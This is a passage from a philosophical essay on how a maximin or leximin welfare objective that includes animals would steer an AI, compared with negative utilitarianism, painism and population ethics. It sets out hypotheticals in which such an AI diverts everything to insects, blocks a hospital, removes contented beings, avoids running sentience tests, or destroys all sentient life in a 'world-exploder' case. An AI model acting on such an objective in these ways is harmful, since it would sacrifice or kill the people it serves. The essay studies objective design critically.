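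Leximin removes the indifference but still gives priority to the worst-off. If the AI treats one larva, the list of welfare levels, from lowest to highest, begins with 999,999 entries of −60 and then −59. If it cures human B, the list begins with a million entries of −60. The two lists first differ at the millionth place, where −59 is higher than −60, so the AI treats the larva and then the next one. As long as the same resources could help either a larva or human B, human B has to wait until all million larvae have reached −40, which takes 20 million units of welfare.

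With realistic numbers, the queue of animals ahead of humans is very long. If one in a thousand of the world's 20 quadrillion ants were at the bottom, and helping each one cost a cent, helping them all would cost 200 billion dollars. The AI would have to spend that again for every new generation. Humans would get only resources that couldn't help the ants. They might get a surgeon's time, but not money, electricity or computing power, because a clever enough AI could use almost all of these to help insects.

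Leximin can also block ordinary projects that have nothing to do with animal welfare. Only individuals whose welfare depends on the choice affect a leximin comparison. Suppose a hospital would raise a thousand people's welfare from −40 to 0, but building it would crush a larva, which would die at −60 instead of staying at −20. The lowest welfare among those affected is −40 without the hospital and −60 with it, so the AI does not build it. The AI might build it if the larva would have died just as badly anyway, as larvae often do, so whether a thousand people get a hospital depends on how one insect would otherwise have died.

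### When nothing can raise the minimum

Sometimes the AI cannot raise the lowest welfare score. A fish may be dying at the lowest welfare it can have, in a part of the ocean that no machine can reach. New animals may also fall to −60 as fast as the AI can help those already there, so some animal is always at −60. And if the designer scores every moment of every life, including lives that are over, the worst moment may have happened to an animal that died millions of years ago.

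In each of these cases, plain maximin ranks all options equally, except those that make somebody even worse off than the current minimum. The AI's choice among the tied options then depends on details of the program that nobody chose for moral reasons, such as which option comes first in a list. In MaxMin-RLHF, if the worst group's reward is the same for every policy, only the penalty for drifting from the original model is left to optimise, so the best policy is the original model.

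Complete indifference is unlikely, though, because an AI never knows for certain that the fish is out of reach. Suppose it maximises the expected value of W, and some research programme has a one-in-a-billion chance of raising W by one unit. The programme is worth a billionth of a unit, while curing every human disease is worth nothing. An AI that has no reliable way to help the worst-off individual may therefore devote all its resources to long shots. This seems to me a more likely failure than idleness.

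Under leximin, if no option can help the worst-off individual, such as the doomed fish or the long-dead animal, the optimiser compares how the options affect the next worst-off. But if an option has even a tiny chance of helping the fish, the optimiser has to consider the fish again. And if animals are generally worse off than people, the next worst-off individual is probably another wild animal.

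### The same problem in moral philosophy

Philosophers found a version of this problem by asking what egalitarians owe to animals. If welfare should be distributed equally among all who have any, and most animals are worse off than most people, then people should give a large share of their resources to animals. *If you're an egalitarian, how come you're a speciesist?*, a Practical Ethics blog post by the philosopher Catia Faria, traces this conclusion to Peter Vallentyne, who called it the "Problematic Conclusion" in 2005. *Distributive Justice and Animal Welfare* (Morreale, 2021) defines it as a moral obligation to make this transfer, and holds that a welfare theory that includes animals should avoid this conclusion.

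Shelly Kagan's example of giving mice expensive cheese comes from the same debate. In the passage Crummett quotes, Kagan also suggests seeds for birds and carrots for rabbits, but admits that there may not be much we can do for a mouse. Kagan thinks the absurdity arises on four principles: reducing inequality, giving priority to the worse-off, bringing everyone up to an adequate level, and giving everyone what they deserve. The remedies change how animals count. Vallentyne would compare individuals by their fortune, meaning how well they fare relative to what a being with their capacities could attain. Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, would give animals a lower moral status than people.

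Crummett notes that Kagan's complaint could be that it is absurd to say we should actually divert resources to mice, or that it is absurd to regard the gap between mice and people as objectionable at all. Crummett takes up the second, because the first depends on what we could achieve in practice. The first matters far more for someone writing an AI's objective, because an AI acts on its ranking, and under maximin it would divert every resource that could help the worst-off even slightly.

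Economists had raised the objection to unlimited spending before Vallentyne, in cases involving only humans. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, noted that maximin would seem to require medical procedures that barely keep people alive and cost so much that everyone else becomes poor. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagined two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and one with terminal cancer, and only enough antibiotic to treat one of them. As Harsanyi reads it, Rawls's difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who would gain only a few months.

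In a more extreme case, a very expensive treatment would very slightly improve the condition of one severely disabled person, and society could pay for it only by denying higher education to some of its most gifted members. The principle requires the treatment, however many students lose their education and however much it would have meant to them. Harsanyi reports that Rawls accepted such implications because he thought that giving priority to whoever gains most would treat the worst-off merely as a means. Harsanyi replied that refusing somebody a resource is not the same as using them. If it were, refusing the students something of great importance for a trivial gain would be an even worse case of using people.

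Harsanyi conceded that these were "rather special situations" and that in most everyday cases Rawls's theory and utilitarianism would probably recommend much the same thing. That concession no longer holds when wild animals are counted, because there is nearly always some animal in a terrible state whom the AI could help a little by using a lot of resources. Rawls's own reassurance that large gains at the top of a competitive economy tend to come with gains lower down doesn't help either, because wild animals have no jobs or wages through which economic growth could benefit them.

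### Accepting that animals come first

Some philosophers accept the conclusion. Pacheco Faria (2014), in *Equality, Priority and Nonhuman Animals*, argues that egalitarians and prioritarians must give priority to animals' interests because animals are the worst-off. Horta (2016), in *Egalitarianism and Animals*, draws the same conclusion about egalitarianism and applies it to animals that people exploit and to wild animals that need help.

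In a blog post, Faria responds to the complaint that egalitarianism asks too much of us. Faria argues that nobody has explained why demanding less should make a moral theory more plausible, and that any plausible theory will demand hard sacrifices in a world with so much suffering. Egalitarianism is demanding because of the state of the world, and would ask little of us if animals were doing well. One reader objected that helping wild animals is close to a zero-sum game, because whatever favours one animal or species harms another. In reply, Faria insists that we should still relieve the suffering we can.

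This is a good reply to anyone who objects only because the beneficiary is an insect. If the larva really is at −60, its suffering is worse than human B's, and being a larva does not make it any less bad. But the reply does not justify preferring one unit for the larva to forty for human B. If the larva were replaced by human C, also at −60, who would gain one unit from the treatment, I think most people would still cure human B, and species could not be the reason because both are human. Arrow and Harsanyi objected to absolute priority for the worst-off, which is just as hard to defend when everyone involved is human.

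Faria and Horta don't need absolute priority either. Animal Ethics, which recommends their papers, says egalitarians always value other things besides equality, such as less suffering or a better situation overall. In its example, very happy individuals give up seven days of happiness for seven of discomfort so that the worst-off can exchange six days of discomfort for six of happiness. Egalitarians would accept that loss, but utilitarians would not. Accepting seven days of loss for six of gain is still very far from accepting forty for one, let alone any number for one, as absolute priority requires.

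### Why larger benefits to humans don't rescue maximin

Egalitarians can try to avoid the Problematic Conclusion with the malaria-net argument that the same money usually does more for a person than for a mouse. Faria (2023), in *Priority*, discusses a similar argument called the "Deflation Approach", which holds that helping animals produces less value because they have a lower capacity for welfare. Brouwer and van der Deijl make the argument on behalf of prioritarians, suggest that some egalitarians could use it too, and admit that it may fail for views that aim to bring everyone up to an adequate level.

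The argument needs an exchange rate between the larva's welfare and human B's. Suppose a designer counts one unit for the larva as equal to k units for human B. In the original choice, curing human B gains 40 units and treating the larva gains 1. The AI therefore cures human B if k is below 40 and treats the larva if k is above 40. A strong egalitarian might set k at 10, and the AI would still cure human B. Under maximin no finite k applies, so even a thousandth of a unit for the larva outweighs any benefit to human B.

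Even with an exchange rate, the argument compares one person with one animal, but an AI might be able to help many animals at once. If a small change in how farmers spray their fields raised the welfare of a million larvae by one unit each, and cost as much as curing human B, the larvae would gain a million units in total, compared with 40 for human B. Both a prioritarian and a utilitarian would then favour the larvae. So the weaker views favour humans only while helping large numbers of small animals remains difficult or expensive.

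Brouwer and van der Deijl give some reasons why helping mice is difficult. Giving them cheese may disturb their habitat, making them safer may harm other animals, and they cannot tell us which changes they would want. If we are obliged to do only what we can do, our duties to mice may be quite small. This is a fair point for a person with a limited budget and many other obligations, but it gives much less protection against an AI with a maximin objective, because the difficulty of helping mice does not make helping humans any more valuable to the AI. If a mouse is the worst-off individual and nobody knows how to improve its life, the AI has a reason to look for a way and no comparably strong reason to stop.

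## How far the result coincides with negative utilitarianism

An AI that works only to help the worst-off creature it counts looks much like a negative utilitarian. Contestabile (2005), in *Negative Utilitarianism and Justice*, finds that Rawls's difference principle accords well with the intentions of negative utilitarianism. One difference Contestabile lists is that negative utilitarianism covers all sentient beings, whereas Rawls's theory has no principle to protect those who cannot enter a contract. Adding animals to a maximin objective removes that difference, but others remain, and some would lead a maximin AI and a negative utilitarian one to help entirely different creatures.

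### The forms of negative utilitarianism

Negative utilitarianism is a family of views that give reducing suffering priority over increasing happiness. Its slogan comes from Karl Popper, who proposed in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* to aim at "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" instead of the greatest happiness. R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) named the view and raised its best-known objection. Popper probably never held it as his only principle, since he listed it with two others, tolerance for the tolerant and no tyranny. R. N. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, wrote in a later work, also called *Negative utilitarianism*, that we should be charitable and not read Popper as holding it alone.

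In the simple form, only total suffering counts. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, defines it as the view that an act is right exactly when no alternative would leave a smaller total of negative well-being. In symbols, the AI looks for the outcome with the lowest

N(x) = sum over i in S of max(0, −u_i(x))

The formula for N leaves out happiness. In the running example, human A is at 80 and the mouse is at 5, so neither adds to N. Human B is at −40 and the larva is at −60, so N is 40 + 60 = 100.

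Lexical negative utilitarianism compares total suffering first and, if two outcomes contain the same amount, ranks the one with more happiness higher. On the lexical threshold view, which the EA Forum's *Negative utilitarianism* traces to Toby Ord and Brian Tomasik in 2013, enough happiness can outweigh milder suffering, but no amount can outweigh suffering beyond a certain point. Weaker forms only give suffering extra weight.

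Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, makes the threshold view precise. Let X be any population, let Y be any population that consists only of good lives, and let [L] be one person whose whole life is at the terrible level L. The view holds that there is some L for which

X is better than X + Y + [L]

so adding one such life makes the world worse, however many good lives come with it. Mogensen derives this from two main premises. The first is that some population of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living. The second is that enough of those slightly bad lives outweigh any number of good ones.

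The proof also assumes that any two populations are comparable, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to it. If one tortured life were at least as good as some number k of slightly bad lives, then m tortured lives would be at least as good as m × k slightly bad ones, which contradicts the first premise when m is large enough. So a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. Since enough slightly bad lives outweigh any number of good ones, a single tortured life also outweighs any number of good ones. Mogensen doesn't claim that we should accept this conclusion, and suggests that the argument may instead be a reason to give up the first premise.

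The view that some suffering cannot be compensated is very close to worst-off domination, because one life at the bottom outweighs everybody else's happiness. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld supports this view with intuitions about an older version of the case in Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a blissful city's happiness depends on the misery of one child. Mogensen thinks that readers are reacting to the city's use of the child. If the child instead lived in a distant country, and people could help only by destroying Omelas, Mogensen would no longer feel that the city's happiness was too little to justify leaving the child there. Most wild animals are in the distant child's position, since nobody's happiness depends on a larva dying slowly. The story therefore gives less support to an AI that would wreck human life for the larva's sake.

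### Painism

The existing theory closest to maximin over all sentient beings is "painism", named in 1990 by the psychologist Richard Ryder, who had coined "speciesism" in 1970. In *Speciesism and Painism*, Ryder uses "pain" to mean every negative experience, including fear, boredom and grief. He holds that pain counts equally in a human, a dog or a robot that can feel it, and that our main duty is to reduce the pain of others, starting with the "Maximum Sufferer". Ryder refuses to add pains across individuals, so in his view the number of victims of a disaster doesn't matter morally, and one individual in agony matters more than a million who suffer slightly.

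Ryder says that a painist doctor at a large accident would give immediate help to those in agony, even if they are going to die, and to those whose lives are at risk. Once the Maximum Sufferers have relief, the doctor would move on to the new Maximum Sufferers, and so on. This is roughly leximin applied to those in pain, one patient at a time.

Ryder's view differs slightly from the AI objective because it measures an individual's pain by intensity multiplied by duration, and counts only recent pain. The larva's three days at −60 involve as much pain as four and a half days of human B's illness, so if "recent" covers the last week, the Maximum Sufferer is human B.

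Painism also restricts what anyone may do to help. Ryder holds that causing severe pain without consent is never justified, but that causing slight, brief pain may be justified if it spares someone else severe pain. A maximin AI would lower human A from 80 to −58 to raise the larva by one unit, which a painist would refuse to do. Ryder admits these restrictions are arbitrary and treats them as axioms. They don't follow from the priority for the Maximum Sufferer, so a designer who wants them has to add them separately.

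Joost Leuven and Tatjana Višak discussed Ryder's case against utilitarianism in *Ryder's Painism and his Criticism of Utilitarianism* (2012). In *Painism Defended* (2015), Ryder responded to several criticisms of his theory, argued further against adding pains across individuals, and questioned trading pains off against pleasures. His objection to adding is that nobody experiences the total. That is true, but it doesn't show that numbers are irrelevant. If two mice burn instead of one, nobody feels a double pain, but a second mouse is in pain. Besides, Ryder multiplies intensity by duration within one life, although nobody feels three days of pain at once either.

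Ryder also objects that utilitarianism would let a group of sadists torture a victim if their combined pleasure were large enough. Refusing to let pleasure outweigh pain is enough to block this. Simple negative utilitarianism gives the sadists' pleasure no weight but still adds up the pains.

### The same list, different choices

Suppose first that the AI can't affect who exists. It can either raise the larva's welfare from −60 to −59 or raise human B's from −40 to 0. Maximin favours the larva. Simple negative utilitarianism counts a unit of suffering the same whoever has it. Treating the larva lowers total suffering from 100 to 99, while curing human B lowers it to 60, so under this view the AI cures human B.

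The two rules differ even more sharply when one option helps far more beings than the other. Suppose an AI can raise one being from −100 to 0, or a billion beings from −99 to 0, but not both. Maximin favours helping the one, because the lowest remaining level is then −99 instead of −100. Painism also favours the one. Simple negative utilitarianism favours the billion, because helping them removes 99 billion units of suffering instead of 100. Anyone who thinks the billion should clearly come first has an objection to maximin that a negative utilitarian can share.

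Negative utilitarianism doesn't favor humans more than maximin does. If a larva can't fall below −7, a maximin AI helps human B no matter how many larvae are dying. Negative utilitarianism adds up suffering, so many mildly suffering insects can easily outweigh human B. Six larvae at −7 together suffer more than human B, and twenty quadrillion of them suffer 140 quadrillion units. Even if each larva were only at −0.01, about 4,000 of them would match human B.

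Under both maximin and negative utilitarianism, the AI should sacrifice the happiness of the well-off to relieve the worst-off, but the two rules differ when the sacrifice causes more suffering than it relieves. If the AI could raise the larva by one unit only by lowering human A from 80 to 1, it should do so under both rules, since the larva would suffer less and human A would still not be suffering. If human A had to drop to −58, total suffering would rise from 100 to 157, so a negative utilitarian would refuse, but a maximin AI would go ahead.

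Maximin and negative utilitarianism also differ when nobody suffers. Suppose the four levels are 80, 30, 5 and 2, and the AI can raise the lowest from 2 to 3 by lowering the highest from 80 to 10. Maximin favours the change. Simple negative utilitarianism ranks the two outcomes equally, because total suffering is zero in both. Lexical negative utilitarianism opposes the change, because its tie-break is total happiness, which would fall by 69 units.

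### When the AI can change who exists

A capable AI could affect which animals come into existence, for example by reducing the fertility of insects. The designer must therefore decide how W treats beings who exist in only some outcomes. The simplest choice is to take the minimum over only the beings who exist. Another is to include every possible being and score nonexistence as 0, the neutral level. The table shows what happens as the AI removes individuals from the running example.

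| Who exists | Minimum over those who exist | Minimum with nonexistence as 0 | Total suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | −60 | −60 | 100 |
| Human A, the mouse and human B | −40 | −40 | 40 |
| Human A and the mouse | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Human A alone | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody | undefined | 0 | 0 |

If absent beings aren't counted, preventing the larva's existence raises the score by 20, and preventing human B's raises it by another 45. A negative utilitarian would favour both changes. But the rule also favours removing the contented mouse, which harms nobody and isn't suffering, because human A is better off. If a second person had a welfare of 79, the rule would favour removing that person too. Bossert (1990), in *Maximin welfare orderings with variable population size*, derived an ordering of this kind from axioms. Zuber (2018), in *Population-adjusted egalitarianism*, points out a drawback,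 which is that the ordering ranks a single individual above any population, however large, whose worst-off member fares even slightly worse. For example, it ranks one person at 80 above ten billion at 79.

The last step, from human A to nobody, depends on how W treats an empty world. An empty set has no lowest member, so W is undefined there, and in many programming languages taking the minimum of an empty list produces an error. Mathematicians often set the greatest lower bound of an empty set to plus infinity. A programmer who followed that convention would rank the empty world above every other.

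Zuber proposes a repair that gives credit for population size. If the lowest welfare level is positive, the designer multiplies it by a factor κ_n that starts at 1 for a single individual and never falls as the number of individuals n rises. One such sequence is 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. With this sequence, ten billion people at 79 score about 158, while one person at 80 scores 80. The repair does little for the mouse, because its welfare can't rise above 10. Any world that contains it therefore scores below 20 and still ranks below a world with only human A, which scores 80.

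A factor that grows without limit, such as κ_n = n, would save the mice, since human A and sixteen mice at 5 would score 85. But Zuber proves that every unbounded sequence of factors leads to what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than ten billion excellent lives. The factor also has no effect while anyone is suffering, because Zuber leaves negative minimums unadjusted. A world with a larva at −60 scores −60 whatever the size of its population.

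Maximin and negative utilitarianism differ over adding individuals, and this difference matters more for wild animals. Zuber shows that population-adjusted maximin violates the principle that adding a life with negative welfare makes an outcome worse. If one larva is already at −60, an AI could create a billion more at −59 and W would stay the same, while total suffering would rise by 59 billion units. Under maximin, but not under negative utilitarianism, an AI could build farms full of miserable insects for some other purpose without making the outcome worse, provided none of the insects fared worse than the worst-off wild animal.

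The result changes if nonexistence counts as 0. As long as at least one possible being is absent from every outcome, the rule becomes

W(x) = min(0, lowest welfare of anyone who exists)

The AI no longer has any reason to remove the mouse, because worlds with and without it both score 0. The empty world also scores 0, the highest possible score, so it ties for best with every world in which nobody suffers. Simple negative utilitarianism has exactly the same set of best worlds. The two rules still rank worlds with suffering differently. Under maximin, a world with one larva at −61 is worse than a world with a million larvae at −60, but under negative utilitarianism it is far better.

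Leximin breaks the tie in favour of happy lives. After comparing the sufferers, it compares individuals at or above neutral, and someone at 5 ranks above an absent being at 0. It therefore ranks a world of contented beings above an empty one, as lexical negative utilitarianism does. Economists call this version critical-level leximin. The critical level here is 0, which means that adding someone at 0 makes the world neither better nor worse.

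*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) calls the maximin rule's features "extreme and implausible", partly because adding one person just below the critical level makes things worse, however many people are added above it. The rule also goes wrong when everyone is happy. It ranks a world of ten billion and one people at 1 above a world of ten billion people at 80, because the extra person is absent from the smaller world and counts as 0 there. A lexical negative utilitarian would compare total happiness and choose the smaller world.

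### Killing and preventing births

The table measures welfare at a single moment, so an AI could remove individuals from the count by killing them. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, warn that applying a population principle to a single period may recommend killing people whose lives are worth living. For example, average utilitarianism would recommend painlessly killing anyone with below-average welfare if nobody else were affected. They therefore compare complete histories of the universe, using each individual's lifetime welfare. Killing someone then shortens their life but doesn't reduce the number of individuals who ever live.

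Counting lifetime totals even after death protects a contented mouse, at least from a maximin AI. A mouse that lives for two years at +5 per year has a lifetime total of 10. If the AI kills it after one year, the mouse still counts, with a total of 5. If the mouse has the lowest lifetime total, killing it lowers W.

Lifetime measures don't protect someone from being killed if their remaining life would be bad. Human B, who would spend 50 years at −40, has a lifetime total of −2,000. A painless death after 20 years makes it −800 and raises the minimum. A cure that left human B at neutral for the other 30 years would also give −800, so maximin ranks the killing and this cure equally. If the cure brought 30 years at +30, the total would be 100, and the AI would have a reason to prefer the cure. A negative utilitarian who adds up suffering moment by moment would be indifferent between the killing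 and either cure, because all three leave human B with the same 20 years of suffering and the good years are not counted.

Preventing a birth differs from killing because a being who never lives has no lifetime total. If the minimum excludes beings who never live, a lifetime maximin AI would not kill a contented mouse with the lowest lifetime total, but it would have prevented that mouse's birth. If nonexistence counts as 0, the AI has a reason to prevent a life only if its total would be negative.

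A complete history includes everyone who has ever lived, so an empty world is no longer an option. If the worst life is already in the past, preventing every future life can't raise W. Under negative utilitarianism, there is still a case for ending all births, because each future life that contains suffering adds to the total.

### The benevolent world-exploder

R. N. Smart objects to simple negative utilitarianism by imagining a ruler with a weapon that can kill all human beings instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and the theory makes it the ruler's duty. Smart thinks the act would plainly be wicked. The same reasoning would recommend murdering individuals painlessly, and perhaps slightly painfully, since the toothache and illness ahead of most people outweigh the pain of a brief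 stab in the back. Smart calls the ruler a "benevolent world-exploder" and says a sincere negative utilitarian would have to see the ruler as a saviour of the animals, too.

A maximin AI that counts animals would have no reason to use the weapon Smart first describes. Killing humans A and B leaves the larva at −60, so W stays the same, although total suffering falls from 100 to 60. If humans are the only beings likely to help the larva, the AI has a reason to protect them. But with nonexistence at 0 and welfare measured at each future moment, a weapon that killed all sentient life would raise W from −60 to 0. Curing every suffering animal on Earth would also raise W to 0, but it would be far harder, and plain maximin gives the AI no reason to prefer the cure.

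Defenders of negative utilitarianism have mostly replied that destroying the world would not work as intended. *From The Decrease of Suffering to The Destruction of The World* (Tabatabaei, 2026) collects their replies. David Pearce argues that nobody could plan and carry out the extinction of all sentient life without causing immense distress. Clark Wolf similarly argues that killing the most miserable people would make everyone else live in fear. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm not a negative utilitarian* describes Wolf's own principle for population choices as "negative critical level utilitarianism".

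These replies have some force for a negative utilitarian, because fear adds to total suffering, but almost none for maximin. If billions of people spent their last months in terror at −30, W would still depend on the larva at −60. Under maximin, only a death worse than anything already happening would count against the plan. Smart's example also specifies a sudden, painless weapon, and an AI able to destroy all sentient life might well be able to act without warning.

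John Watkins replied that sentient life might evolve again, so the destruction would not end suffering permanently. Critics answer that millions of years without suffering would still be an improvement, and for a negative utilitarian they are right. Watkins's reply is much stronger under maximin. If a single creature evolved a billion years later and suffered at −60, the lowest point in the future would be as low as it would have been without the destruction.

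Harry Acton, Watkins's fellow defender of Popper, distinguished reducing suffering from eliminating it. J. J. C. Smart replied that this was like denying that zero is a number. His reply seems right for an optimiser, since an AI that minimises a quantity will reduce it to zero if it can. Tabatabaei concludes that negative utilitarians need a further principle, such as a right to life. Matti Häyry has instead tried a wider set of values and, according to *On Matti Häyry's Exit Duty Generator*, expects the revised theory to yield no recommendation to end the existence of suffering people. Painism's ban on causing severe pain would not rule out using the weapon, because the weapon is painless. Ryder says that a painless death matters because of the grief it causes, but the explosion would leave nobody to grieve.

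Knutsson replies differently, arguing that traditional utilitarianism faces a similar problem. Under traditional utilitarianism, it would be right to kill everyone and replace them with slightly happier beings, even if the people killed were living in a paradise without suffering. Simple negative utilitarianism would not recommend that replacement, since there is no suffering to remove. Maximin over whoever exists at a moment would recommend it whenever the worst-off replacement fared better than the worst-off inhabitant of the paradise. So a designer who rejects negative utilitarianism because of the world-exploder and adopts this version of maximin instead also takes on the replacement problem.

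Knutsson also doubts that killing everyone would reduce suffering in practice. Without humans, there would be room for more wild animals and nobody to help them. An AI that wiped us out might also spread through space and create vastly more sentient beings. Knutsson counts this as a reason for negative utilitarians not to use AI to kill everyone. That reason, too, is weaker under maximin, because new beings don't lower W unless one of them fares worse than the current worst-off.

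Some negative utilitarians accept the premise of Smart's objection, that an empty world would be best, without endorsing the use of a weapon to bring it about. Knutsson holds elsewhere that the best possible population size is zero. Mogensen notes that supporters of the threshold view can resist the objection more easily. They can set the threshold so low that perhaps nobody will ever live a life below it, and a ranking of populations doesn't by itself imply that anyone should kill. But an AI built to maximise its ranking would try to bring about whatever population it ranks highest.

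### Where the match is exact

If exactly one individual suffers in every available outcome, total suffering is −W(x), so maximin and simple negative utilitarianism rank the outcomes the same way. That condition will practically never hold when wild animals are counted. When several individuals suffer, the two rules agree only if the option that most improves the welfare of the worst-off also removes the most suffering.

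Leximin more closely resembles the lexical threshold view. For a fixed population, it compares two outcomes at the lowest welfare level where they contain different numbers of individuals, and ranks the outcome with fewer individuals at that level higher, whatever happens to everyone above it. In effect, it puts a threshold at every welfare level, whereas Mogensen's view needs only one, deep in the negative range. If nonexistence counts as 0, adding one life at any negative level also makes the world worse under leximin, no matter how many good lives are added with it. Leximin therefore satisfies Mogensen's definition even for a life at −1.

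Whether maximin ranks an empty world among the best depends on how it counts beings who don't exist. If the AI can't change who lives, neither maximin nor simple negative utilitarianism gives it a reason to prefer an empty world. If maximin scores nonexistence as 0, the two rules have the same best worlds, including the empty one. If maximin instead ignores absent beings, it would remove a contented mouse merely because a human was happier, which no form of negative utilitarianism recommends.

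## Beings of uncertain sentience: probability weights and thresholds

The examples so far have treated the dying larva as sentient, although the probability that it feels anything is only 0.3. A designer can account for this doubt by weighting the larva's welfare by that probability, or by including only beings whose probability of sentience is above a threshold. Both methods are familiar from debates about animal welfare, but they give odd results when the objective is a minimum.

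### Evidence of feeling in fish, crustaceans and insects

An animal can flinch from harm by reflex, without feeling anything, so researchers look for responses that a reflex would not explain. In 2021 the philosopher Jonathan Birch and colleagues drew up eight criteria for pain for the UK government, listed in ScienceAlert's *Crickets Respond to Injuries in a Way That Suggests They Feel Pain*. Three concern the nervous system. The animal has receptors for harmful stimuli, brain regions that combine information from different sources, and nerve pathways between the two. The other five concern behaviour. Painkillers change the animal's response to harm, and it weighs harm against reward, tends its wounds, learns from harmful events and seeks out painkillers when injured. *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?* (Crump, Gibbons and colleagues, 2023) argues that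 each criterion an animal meets makes pain more likely, though meeting all eight would not prove it.

Most scientists accept that all vertebrates can feel pain, though some still doubt that fish can. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, thinks the evidence for fish is strong but that real uncertainty remains.

For crustaceans, much of the evidence comes from electric shocks. Elwood (2025), in *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, reviews experiments in which crustaceans left a dark shelter after a shock and later avoided it, but left less readily when they seemed to have more to lose by leaving. Kasiouras, Rotllant and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of analgesia on the response to a noxious stimulus*, shocked Norway lobsters for ten seconds. All 13 undrugged lobsters flipped their tails to escape, compared with 7 of 13 given lidocaine and 3 of 13 given aspirin. The drugs should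 have made no difference if the current had simply driven the muscles. The aspirin result is less secure because no lobster received an injection without aspirin.

In *Can insects feel pain?* (2022), Gibbons, Crump and colleagues applied the eight criteria to six orders of insects. Adult flies and cockroaches met six of them, while bees, wasps and ants met four. With evidence from a May 2026 experiment, crickets now meet five, according to VICE's *Scientists Have New Sympathy for Crickets. Reptiles Disagree*. Researchers touched one antenna of each of 80 house crickets with a probe heated to 65 °C. They report in Down To Earth's *370 billion crickets are farmed for food every year* that the crickets were more than twice as likely to groom that antenna after the heated touch as after an unheated touch or none, and groomed it for about four times as long.

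Ants also stay sensitive after an injury. *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia* (Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes, 2026) reports on ants that had the end of one leg cut off. When slowly warmed on a hot plate four days later, they sped up at 36 °C, while uninjured ants did so only at 38 °C. Ants with burns gave less consistent results. The paper also cites experiments in which fruit fly larvae reacted more strongly to heat for about a day after ultraviolet light damaged their skin. These experiments are closer to the case of the dying larva.

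None of these findings gives a probability of sentience. Meeting six of eight criteria does not make a fly 75 percent likely to be sentient, and there is no agreed way to convert criteria met into a probability. The 0.3 and the welfare levels in the example are invented, and any real probability would be largely a judgement call.

### Multiplying welfare by the probability of sentience

The simplest discount multiplies each being's welfare by its probability of sentience, p_i:

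W_p(x) = min over i in S of p_i × u_i(x)

The larva's −60 becomes −18. If the two humans and the mouse are certainly sentient, human B, at −40, is now the worst-off, and the AI cures human B.

This multiplication is correct for a sum, because a being contributes its welfare if it is sentient and nothing if it isn't. The expected total is therefore the sum of the weighted levels, here 80 − 40 + 5 − 18 = 27. The weighted minimum has no such justification, because the larva is either at −60 or has no welfare at all, so no being is at −18 in either case.

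The trouble with multiplying welfare by the probability of sentience is obvious above neutral. Suppose a bee and a human are both contented at 10, and the bee has a 0.3 probability of being sentient. The bee's weighted level is 3, so the AI treats it as worse off than the human. If everyone else is above 3, the AI will try to make the bee happier, and will rank it below the human until its welfare passes about 33. A being with a one-in-a-thousand chance of sentience scores 0.06 even at a blissful 60. Doubt about a being's sentience therefore lowers its priority when it might be suffering and raises it when it might be happy, which is surely the reverse of what the designer wanted.

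Unlike plain maximin on a fixed list, the weighted version also depends on where the scale puts its zero. If the designer added 100 to every level, human B would be at 60 and the larva at 40, which the weight would reduce to 12. The larva would be the worst-off again, although no one's life had changed.

A designer could apply the weights only to negative levels, leaving the contented bee at 10. That removes the absurdity about happy bees, but a stranger one remains, because the AI can have a reason to avoid evidence about sentience. Suppose a conclusive test could show whether the larva is sentient. Before the test, W_p is −40. Afterwards there is a 0.3 chance that it is −60 and a 0.7 chance that it is still −40, for an average of −46. The AI therefore has a reason not to run the test unless the result would help it do something useful.

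### The expected minimum

The average of −46 suggests a better rule. The AI can treat the larva's sentience as an unknown fact about who belongs on the list, work out the minimum for each possibility, and then take the average:

0.3 × (−60) + 0.7 × (−40) = −46

This rule handles the bee correctly, because the lowest level is 10 whether or not the bee is sentient. Adding 100 to every level adds 100 to every score, so the rankings stay the same. An honest test also leaves the average at −46, so the AI has no reason to avoid testing.

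Easing the larva's condition to −59 would raise the expected minimum to −45.7. Curing human B would raise it to −18, because there is a 70 percent chance that the larva feels nothing, in which case the lowest level would rise from −40 to 0. The AI therefore cures human B, and would do so unless the larva's probability of sentience were above 40/41, or about 98 percent.

In general, the AI can line up the beings from worst-off to best-off. A small benefit to one of them then counts in proportion to

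p_k × the product of (1 − p_j) over everyone worse off than k

assuming the probabilities are independent. This is the chance that k is sentient and nobody below k is. The larva's share is 0.3 and human B's is 0.7, so there is now a finite exchange rate between them, which plain maximin never allows. Better-off beings remain unprotected. The AI would still lower human A from 80 to −39 to raise the larva by one unit, since human A would not be the worst-off in either case. It would refuse to lower human A to −58, because that would probably lower the minimum by 18.

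The expected minimum also works well for beings that are very numerous and very unlikely to be sentient. In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo (2023) describes how utilitarians could end up putting microbes first, a problem he calls "Pascal's bugging". If 10^30 bacteria each have a one-in-a-billion chance of sentience, and a welfare of −0.001 if sentient, their expected suffering adds up to 10^18 units, about a million times more than 8.2 billion people could suffer at −100 each. Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept this sort of implication in theory, though they may be able to avoid it in practice. The bacteria don't affect the expected minimum, however many there are, because −0.001 is never the lowest level while human B is at −40. Their one-in-a-billion chance of sentience would matter only if they could suffer vastly more than anybody else.

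### A thousand doubtful species

Small probabilities become a problem when they belong to many different kinds of being. Suppose there are 1,000 species, each with a 1 percent chance of being sentient, and each with one individual at −60. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one species is sentient is

1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 0.99996

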